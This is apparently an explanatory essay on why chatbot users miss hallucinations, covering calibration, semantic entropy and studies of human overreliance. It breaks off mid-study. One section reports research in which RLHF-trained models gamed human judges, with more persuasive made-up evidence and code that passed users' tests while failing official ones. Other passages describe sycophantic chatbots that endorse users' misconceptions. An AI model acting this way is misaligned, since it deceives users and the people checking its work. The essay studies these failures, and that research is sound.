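On a multiple-choice question, one letter stands for the whole answer, so researchers can read the model's confidence from the probability of that letter. But chatbots usually answer in sentences, and many different sentences can have the same meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* deals with this by asking the model the same question several times, usually ten, and grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. For example, "Within two months" and "no later than two months after you leave" would go together.

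The method then computes how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c

where *p*_c is the share of the probability that falls in group *c*. When the researchers can't see the model's probabilities, they simply use the share of the answers. If all ten answers to Carol's question say two months, the entropy is 0. If six say two months and four say 14 days, it is about 0.67. If there are five different answers, each given twice, it is about 1.61.

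One test question was what the protein STARD10 does. The model gave a different function each time, so the entropy was high and the method correctly flagged a confabulation. The method also raised a false alarm when a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", because the software put the answers in separate groups.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of models and tasks. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Semantic entropy scored 0.790. Entropy calculated by counting each wording separately, even when the meaning was the same, scored 0.691, and asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.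 The models tested, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, are now old, and the self-judging method improved with model size, so the ranking could be different for the best models of 2026.

Checking longer answers takes an extra step because a paragraph makes many claims at once. The researchers extracted 150 factual claims from 21 short biographies written by GPT-4 and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then asked GPT-4 those questions afresh and compared the new answers with the original claim. This detected confabulations better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

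Entropy still does not reveal errors that a chatbot repeats every time. If Carol's chatbot answered "14 days" on all ten attempts, the entropy would be 0, the same as for a correct answer that the model always gives.

### The default "can't answer" pathway

Researchers have also looked for signs of uncertainty in a model's internal computations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now outdated model. The researchers identified "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

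"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a pathway leading to a refusal is active by default. Unless something suppresses it, the model replies that it doesn't have enough information to answer. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a feature for familiar names, which suppresses the refusal, so the model answers. A question about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, leaves the refusal active, and the model declines.

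To check that these features cause the behavior, the researchers activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then said quite consistently that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the familiarity may be enough to suppress the refusal. The model then gives a plausible but false answer. For example, when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked about a less well-known researcher, it declined.

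In these cases the refusal depended on whether the name was familiar, when it should have depended on whether the model had the requested fact. Anthropic's examples are about people, but a similar error is plausible with legal and financial questions. Carol's pension provider may appear on thousands of web pages, while its early withdrawal rule appears on one. A model could recognize the provider's name but have no reliable information about the rule.

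No one knows how many hallucinations arise this way. Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it reveals may be an artifact of the tools. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model can contain a signal that affects whether it answers, and that this signal can be wrong.

### How the signal gets lost

Ordinary text generation discards much of the information about uncertainty. In the example with 60 answers of "two months" and 40 of "14 days", the software generates just one answer. If that answer is "14 days", Carol can't see that "two months" was more likely. The model could have written "probably 14 days", but nothing in the process requires its wording to match its probabilities. It imitates texts such as official pages on deposits, whose writers state the time limit plainly because they have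 looked it up, and it can reproduce their tone without having the right number.

Post-training can also distort the probabilities themselves, and GPT-4 is the best-known example. Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, an entry in an online collection of calibration results, records OpenAI's finding that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice benchmarks and became less so after post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a range of exams, so the worse calibration did not come with a general loss of ability.

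The same pattern appears in more recent experiments on many other models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, short factual questions and two sets of math problems. The researchers asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

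Comparing three versions of the model Mistral-7B helps to identify the cause. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had additional training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation that training on example answers, like pretraining, tends to keep the probabilities accurate, while training on preferences makes preferred answers more probable without the same pressure toward accuracy.

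Reasoning before answering complicates calibration. To be calibrated, a base model must in effect estimate how likely each answer is before it writes the first word, which it can't do on a hard math problem until it has worked through the steps. Base models that reasoned were underconfident on math: their most common answer was usually right, but it appeared in a smaller share of the 50 attempts than its accuracy warranted. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school math and overconfident on harder problems.

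The problem therefore remained in late 2025, at least in the models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. They found little sign that more capable models were better calibrated, but they did not test the leading chatbots of 2026.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports calibration errors for the stated confidence of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The errors were 0.33 and 0.27 when the models rated how funny edited headlines were, and 0.62 and 0.45 on one scale for rating emotion in texts. Stated confidence can therefore be badly off in fairly recent models. But rating humor is quite different from answering a factual question, so these results are of little help in judging how far to trust a stated "90 percent" on tenancy law.

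Researchers can correct much of the error afterward. In one test in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, further training designed to restore calibration cut the calibration error of a preference-trained model from 0.195 to 0.024. A simple statistical correction also brought the errors of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on both rating tasks down to about 0.03 or less. On the headlines, however, the corrected figures were barely more informative than stating 50 percent every time, which would earn a Brier score of 0.25, compared with about 0.23 for the two models.

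*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes its own way to improve calibration, but warns that it may increase users' trust in answers that can still be wrong. A corrected probability also makes no difference to Carol if the chatbot still writes "within 14 days" without qualification.

### Why the models of 2023 rarely hedged

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models put uncertainty into words. They gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 sets of instructions, for a total of 125,244 queries. They then searched the answers for phrases expressing certainty ("I'm confident") or doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe").

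When the prompt contained only the question, just 5 percent of the answers included a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Explicit requests to express one or the other raised the share to 65 percent. Averaged over all the prompts with added instructions, answers expressed certainty more often (20 percent) than doubt (14 percent).

Answers that expressed certainty, with phrases like "I'm certain," were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for answers that expressed doubt and 25 percent for random guessing. Even so, the certain-sounding answers were wrong almost half the time. Leaving such phrases out doesn't make users much more cautious. In a separate trivia experiment, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

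To find where this style came from, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often. That training normally uses a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will prefer. The researchers tested a publicly available one on questions about capital cities, varying only the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, those introduced with an expression of certainty scored 0.82, and those introduced with an expression of doubt scored −1.86, so a chatbot trained to raise that score would learn to drop phrases like "I think".

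The human choices used to train the reward model showed a weaker form of the same bias. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of the answers people rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so people preferred plain statements to emphatic ones and liked hedged ones least. The bias in these choices is small, and it's unclear how much of the models' style it explains, especially since benchmark scoring also encourages models to guess.

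Developers have since replaced all nine models, and the percentages may be quite different for newer ones. At least one later model, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer far more of the SimpleQA questions than the older o4-mini did. But declining to answer is different from hedging, and that comparison did not measure how the wrong answers were worded.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

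Training on human approval can change more than a model's tone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether it makes errors harder to detect. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the type of training that uses a reward model.)

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgments and were not told whether the model had been through the training yet.

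The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's judgments of arguments on that task, and the other was trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
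|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the change. Carelessness can't explain it either, because participants used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

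Before training, the reading model sometimes gave arguments that began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, or made up evidence that had little to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more persuasive. One participant gave the model's made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing. The programming model's code was harder to read after training, and it passed all the tests participants wrote even when it failed most of the official ones.

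The models were small, at 7 billion parameters, and the participants had little time. Carol can take as long as she likes, but she doesn't have the relevant law in front of her, whereas the participants had the passage. The result also agrees with Liang and colleagues' later finding that training a small Llama model to please users made it claim product features without evidence. Neither experiment measured how convincing a leading 2026 chatbot's wrong answers are.

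Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the harm came from rewarding answers that looked right to a hurried judge. Developers can reward correctness when software can check the answer, as with a math problem or a program. This is much harder for a question about Carol's deposit, because somebody would first have to establish what the law in her country requires.

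## Why readers cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one

A confident tone would matter less if readers could see from the content that an answer was false. Carol can't, because she asked about her deposit to find out something she didn't know. The general argument has four premises:

1. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know.
2. They therefore can't test much of the answer against their own knowledge.
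3. So they judge it largely by its style.
4. Wrong answers have much the same style as right ones.

If all four were strictly true, people would accept wrong answers as often as right ones. None of them is, so readers accept wrong answers slightly less often.

### Objections to the argument

Users often know their own circumstances better than the chatbot does. Carol knows that she has seven years of contributions. If the chatbot states the ten-year rule and concludes that she can withdraw without a penalty, she can catch the mistake by comparing seven with ten. But if it says only "You can withdraw €10,000 without a penalty", she can't catch the mistake unless she already knows the rule. She may also leave out facts that the chatbot needs. She wouldn't think to mention that her pension comes from a former employer unless she already knew that this made a difference.

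In a large experiment on medical advice, people using chatbots did worse than the chatbots did alone. Bean, Payne and others (2026), as summarized by Blanchard and colleagues, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify a relevant condition and decide what to do. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever resources they normally would. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases and chose a suitable course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose a suitable course of action in less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. These figures don't show whether people left out important details or failed to recognize a good answer.

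Readers without any expertise can also notice a contradiction or a sum that doesn't add up. This doesn't help with Carol's deposit, because 14 days and two months are equally sensible limits and nothing else in the answer depends on which is right.

Readers have some reason to judge an answer by its style, because style carries some information about accuracy. A client is right to take a lawyer's hesitation into account. Even the older models that Zhou and colleagues tested were right more often when they expressed certainty than when they expressed doubt. Wrong answers also sometimes look different from right ones, like the self-contradictory arguments that Wen and colleagues' reading model gave before they trained it for human approval. The question is how much of this information readers can use.

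### Sensitivity and bias

A user who accepts most wrong answers may be unable to tell them from right ones, or may accept almost every answer. Psychologists can measure these two causes separately with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell two kinds of things apart.

In signal detection theory, accepting a right answer is a hit and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each answer gives the user an impression of how believable it is, and that the user accepts the answer if this impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions made by right and wrong answers overlap. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the user sets the threshold. A user with a low threshold accepts nearly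 everything, right or wrong.

Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative *c* means the user leans toward accepting answers.

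Suppose Carol accepts 90 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. Her sensitivity is low, at 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44, and her *c* is −1.06, a strong bias toward accepting. She accepts most right answers mainly because she accepts most answers, whether right or wrong.

The table compares her with two other invented users. Each of them receives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

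| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 72 | 16 | 18% |
| Same sensitivity, no bias | 47 | 8 | 15% |
| Sensitivity of 2, no bias | 67 | 3 | 4.5% |

If Carol accepted everything, 20 percent of what she accepted would be wrong, so her judgment lowers that share by only two percentage points. The second user is more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She acts on half as many wrong answers as Carol, but she rejects 33 right ones, compared with Carol's 8. Only the third user, who can tell them apart, avoids most of the errors without rejecting much good advice. A warning that only made Carol more suspicious would make her results more like the second user's.

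Only one of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review lists sensitivity and bias as its outcomes. In that study, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz, and reported that users were less susceptible to the hallucinations when the chatbot was polite. In other experiments, people rate each answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. The usual measure is again the AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, Carol's sensitivity of 0.44 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.62.

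### How well people judged three models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each model also explained its answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

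| Model | Share of answers right | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People could tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance. Assuming bell curves, their sensitivity was between 0.3 and 0.4, a little worse than Carol's in the invented example. The sensitivity of the models' own confidence reached about 1, so it contained a good deal of information about likely errors that the models' explanations left out.

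People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. This result is less certain to apply to everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, including many that were hard for the models. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right could reasonably have expected the models to answer more than 50 or 55 percent of the questions correctly.

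People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, their AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for everyone else, and the researchers found no evidence that the difference was real. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33 percent of cases and the model was right in 39 percent. Few of these people had any special knowledge of the subjects, so they are a fair comparison for Carol but not for a tenancy lawyer.

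A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the certainty stated in the model's answer (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. People responded strongly to the stated certainty, and they were also more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

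In that experiment, the model expressed certainty or doubt regardless of its internal confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the existing ratings of explanations where they did. For example, they kept a rating of an explanation that began "I'm not sure" only if the model's internal confidence had been low. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people who had seen the ordinary explanations.

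This was a simulation, so it doesn't show that a chatbot worded this way would have the same effect on new users. It does suggest that people judged poorly partly because of the models' answers. The participants' own answers were no more accurate in the matched cases, however, because they could recognize a probable error without knowing the right answer. Carol would be better placed, because if the chatbot's answer marked the 14 days as uncertain, she could ask a tenants' association before writing to her landlord.

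### Legal advice from a model and from lawyers

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey in which 45 percent of lay people said they would be likely to use a language model for legal advice. The share ranged from 25 percent for civil disputes to 58 percent for tenancy law. The survey did not establish whether they would act on the advice, so Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 288 people living in Britain.

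Researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from an online forum. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and three British lawyers each answered the questions in one area. In the first experiment, 100 people rated how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice, on a scale from 1 to 9. Half of them were told whether a lawyer or a model had written it. Those who weren't told gave the model's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Those who were told gave 7.42 and 7.30, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 78 other people, none of whom were told the source, the model's advice again scored higher, at 7.08 to the lawyers' 6.82.

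In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell which texts came from the lawyers. Their AUROC was 0.59, slightly better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues found almost the same figure, but this experiment measured a different ability, because people can recognize that a lawyer wrote a text without knowing whether it is correct.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of either set of advice, so readers who preferred the model's texts were not necessarily wrong. One question concerned a man who got stuck on a speed bump, ran away from an angry driver, and was ticketed under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model's answer treated this name as correct and described the section as a ban on obstructing the road unnecessarily. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which forbids breaking a traffic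 order for a particular road. These are different offenses, but both answers sound informed, and neither text gives a lay reader a way to tell which is right.

The researchers don't know why people preferred the model's advice. Length can't be the reason, because the model's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170. The lawyers may have seemed less helpful because they tended to give both sides. In a case about a landlord who had promised that a tenant could keep a dog, for instance, the lawyer called one of the tenant's arguments hard to make. Such a caution is useful, but it doesn't make a client feel more confident about acting.

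### Financial advice in different styles

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring whether people can recognize bad advice. In a laboratory experiment, 64 participants each played an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. A chatbot acting as a financial advisor interviewed them about their preferences and then discussed several companies with them. Participants rated each company as an investment, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores.

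Some participants compared two versions of the chatbot, one instructed to be outgoing, agreeable and open, and the other to be reserved and conscientious. People preferred the outgoing advisor, were more satisfied with it and felt more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice. More generally, Takayanagi and colleagues found that users seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. When the chatbot had misunderstood an investor's preferences in the interview, it could steer them toward unsuitable companies. Participants had none of their own money at stake, and fewer than 64 of them compared the two personalities. Still, the result is a reason not to use customer satisfaction to measure whether a financial chatbot gives good advice.

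Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people choosing a car found searching with a language model more satisfying than ordinary search, even when the language model led them to less accurate decisions.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested whether style alone affects how people judge advice. For each of eight personal-finance problems, the study used three versions of the advice with the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. One imitated the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, another the structured style of a certified financial planner, and the third the informal style of an online forum. Each of 285 American adults rated advice on four of the problems, using ten measures such as clarity, risk of harm and willingness to follow it. Some saw correct labels for the source, some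 wrong ones and some none.

People rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of the ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. When the labels were removed, they still rated it higher on eight. The largest gap without labels, 0.60 standard deviations, was for how well the advice fit the person's situation. People also thought the AI version was more likely to mislead somebody with little financial knowledge. Both versions contained the same facts and recommended the same thing for the same reasons, so people must have been responding to how the advice was presented.

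Correct labels made little difference, but when a label wrongly attributed the AI-style advice to a planner or a forum, people rated its fit and its overall quality 0.42 standard deviations higher than when it had no label. A company that passed off a chatbot's advice as a planner's could therefore expect customers to rate that advice more highly.

These results seem to conflict with the legal experiment, in which people who didn't know the source preferred the model's texts to the lawyers', but the comparison texts were quite different. Kapadia and colleagues wrote theirs to sound like a good financial planner, while the lawyers were unpaid and had to fit their advice into a paragraph, which is not how they normally work. People's ratings in both experiments depended on the form of the advice, so neither experiment shows a general preference for humans or for AI. Neither group of researchers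 tested whether people could spot an error.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, report further results from what appears to be the same experiment. Style, labels and the type of financial decision together explained only 9.8 to 14.8 percent of the variation in people's ratings of quality, trust and intended reliance. Style therefore measurably changes people's judgments, but most of the variation in ratings has other causes. When the researchers added people's other judgments, such as how clear and safe the advice seemed, they could explain 82.9 percent of the variation in intended reliance. That figure is high partly because somebody who likes a piece of advice will probably rate it well on every question.

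### Errors that users could have caught

Lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because people also miss errors they have a way to find. In Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students who were new to machine learning tried to fix two faulty programs. Each student used two chatbots built on the same model, one that agreed with the student's mistaken ideas about what was wrong with the program and one that corrected them. The two behaved alike when the student had no mistaken idea.

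With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time on unhelpful advice and ended up with worse programs. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference. Their software showed them how well each program was performing, which is more feedback than Carol will get before her landlord replies.

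The sample is small, and Bo and colleagues deliberately made one chatbot sycophantic, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people this way. It does suggest why sycophancy is hard to notice. A conflict with what they already believe is one of the few things that can make lay readers doubt an answer, and a sycophantic answer repeats what they believe. A tenant who is sure the landlord can't charge for the carpet will see no reason to question a chatbot that agrees.

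*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how people let errors through. In an experiment with planted misinformation, 77 people had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks. In one, they summarized a scientific article with a chatbot that had changed 11 details, such as replacing the "particulates" flushed out by sneezing with "cells". In another, they planned a trip to Copenhagen from suggestions with 20 errors, including wrong ticket prices. Participants had the article on the screen and could search the web, so they could have checked all of these details.

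The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and looked for behavior associated with keeping more of the errors. In the trip-planning task, the most overreliant users copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing the text. The least reliant users pasted one to three times and often revised what they had pasted. In the trip-planning and summary tasks, less reliant users also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot, and some said they already had a rough idea of what they wanted to write. These are correlations, and a short time limit encourages anyone to copy. But users who already have an idea of what to expect would plausibly notice more errors, because they can compare the chatbot's answer with it.

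The third task was to rank objects by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. Among other false claims, the chatbot said that matches are crucial on the moon because there is little oxygen. Nine people in one overreliant group paused over the chatbot's ranking and then questioned the chatbot about it. One challenged the claim about matches directly by asking, "But there is no air on the moon?" But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its ranking with plausible reasons, and people in this group tended to accept the ranking in the end. One participant wrote about explaining the disagreement to the chatbot and said "it convinced me".

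An ordinary chatbot might have admitted the mistake. But a sycophantic one might also abandon a correct answer when a user objects, so its reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether the answer was right. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, the hesitant users' skepticism worked but their verification failed, because they were right to doubt the answer but checked it by challenging the chatbot.

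Even people whose only task is to evaluate a chatbot's answers can be misled by the form of those answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people assess answers from several chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. Someone asking a chatbot how to get a deposit back is unlikely to be more careful than these evaluators were.

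### What truth-default theory explains

Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people ordinarily believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They consider it only when something prompts them, such as an implausible detail, an obvious motive to lie or a warning from somebody else. This is usually sensible, because most of what people tell each other is honest and nobody has time to check it all. Blanchard and colleagues cite Clare and Levine (2019), who found that people seldom assess the truth of a statement unprompted.

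The theory explains response bias well. Someone who believes by default would have a low threshold like Carol's, and a history of good answers may lower it further. The theory also fits the users who pasted whole paragraphs about Copenhagen without checking them, and the students who didn't notice that one chatbot kept agreeing with them. A fluent answer with nothing odd in it gives readers no prompt to question it.

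The theory can't explain the low sensitivity that Steyvers and colleagues measured, because they asked people how likely each answer was to be right. The participants were already considering whether the answers might be false, and they still did little better than chance. The theory doesn't explain the people who doubted the moon ranking and then gave in either, because something had already prompted them to doubt it. It was also built on conversations between people, and Blanchard and colleagues consider it an open question whether such findings extend to the chatbots that companies and public bodies offer as advisors.

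### What processing fluency explains

People tend to treat the ease with which they take in information, called processing fluency, as a sign that the information is true. In one of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues cite, Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that readers were more likely to judge a statement true when its color made it easy to read. In another, Fazio and others (2015) found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted something the reader knew.

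A chatbot writes smoothly whether or not the content is correct. Readers who judge an answer by how easy it is to read will therefore find right and wrong answers about equally convincing, which would help to explain why even people who try to judge carefully have trouble telling them apart. The financial-advice experiment is consistent with this, since people found the planner and forum versions easier to read than the AI version and thought both were less likely to mislead.

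Other results don't fit the idea that people trust text more when it is easy to read. In the legal experiment, people were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', even though a standard measure of reading difficulty, based on word and sentence length, gave the model's an average score of 72 ("very difficult") and the lawyers' 57 ("difficult"). Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. Long explanations also take more effort to read than short ones, but they made people more confident. Steyvers and colleagues think that readers processed the explanations superficially and used length itself as a cue. Ease of reading also doesn't explain why wrong labels on the financial advice raised people's opinion of it, since the labels didn't change the text.

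## How useful earlier answers lower scrutiny of later ones

Before Carol asks about her deposit, the chatbot has given her forty answers about emails and travel that she was happy with. She might naturally read the next answer less critically than she read the first. Psychologists call this tendency automation complacency, and they studied it in flight simulators decades before ChatGPT.

### What automation complacency is

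Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. The two often go together, but Carol could trust the chatbot and still look up the pension rule because so much money depends on it. Someone who distrusts the chatbot might use its answer unchecked because a deadline is an hour away.

Complacency also differs from laziness, which is a general avoidance of effort, because a complacent person may be working hard on something else. People are complacent only if they monitor a system less than they should, given its reliability and the harm an error could do. Leaving an answer unchecked can be reasonable, since checking takes time and some mistakes hardly matter.

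*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the routine missed. The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

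After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the type of reliability made no difference. General laziness would have hurt performance in that condition too. Some of the automation with constant reliability was consistently poor, so a good record may not be necessary for the effect. People may stop watching a system because its performance doesn't change.

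Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded from many studies that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated task for a person's attention. The review also connected complacency with automation bias, a tendency to favor a machine's advice over human judgment. Researchers had usually treated the two as separate problems.

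Like participants in the simulator, Carol has to divide her attention, because she is moving out of an apartment and the deposit is one of several things she has to deal with. But participants could see the malfunction if they looked at the right part of the screen, whereas nothing in the sentence about the 14 days looks wrong, however carefully Carol reads it. To catch the error, she would have to check another source.

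### What forty unchecked answers can teach

Forty satisfactory answers look like strong evidence of reliability. Suppose Carol began with no idea how reliable the chatbot was and considered every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* answers, of which *s* were right, her estimate of the chance that the next one is right should be

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

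Before the first answer, this comes to 1/2. If she counts all forty answers as right, it comes to 41/42, or about 98 percent.

But nobody checked those answers. If Carol checked five of them and found all five right, they would support an estimate of 6/7, or about 86 percent. The other 35 add no evidence if she would have been just as satisfied with wrong answers. A few of them probably add some, because she would have noticed if the chatbot had sent her to catch a train that didn't exist.

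A user counts every error they don't notice as a correct answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and the user notices one error in five. The user will then notice an error in only 2 percent of answers, and has a 45 percent chance of getting through forty answers without noticing any. If the user noticed every error, that chance would be 1.5 percent.

Further experience would not correct her estimate. If the chatbot's error rate is *e* and she notices a share *d* of its errors, her estimate approaches

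1 − *e* × *d*

which is 98 percent in this example, although the chatbot is right only 90 percent of the time. After a thousand answers, she would be more certain of the wrong figure than she was after forty.

Some real users seem to reason as Carol does. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar systems. One respondent reported trust of 90 to 95 percent because the answers were usually very good. About two-thirds of the users said they had met a hallucination, 18 percent said they had not, and 14 percent were unsure. Users who rarely check answers may not be able to tell whether they have met one.

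### An assistant that was wrong four times in a row

If people learn only from the errors they notice, a chatbot that has given several wrong answers should be as persuasive as one that has given several right ones, as long as nobody points out the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with American undergraduates. The students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is no longer available, and answered them again.

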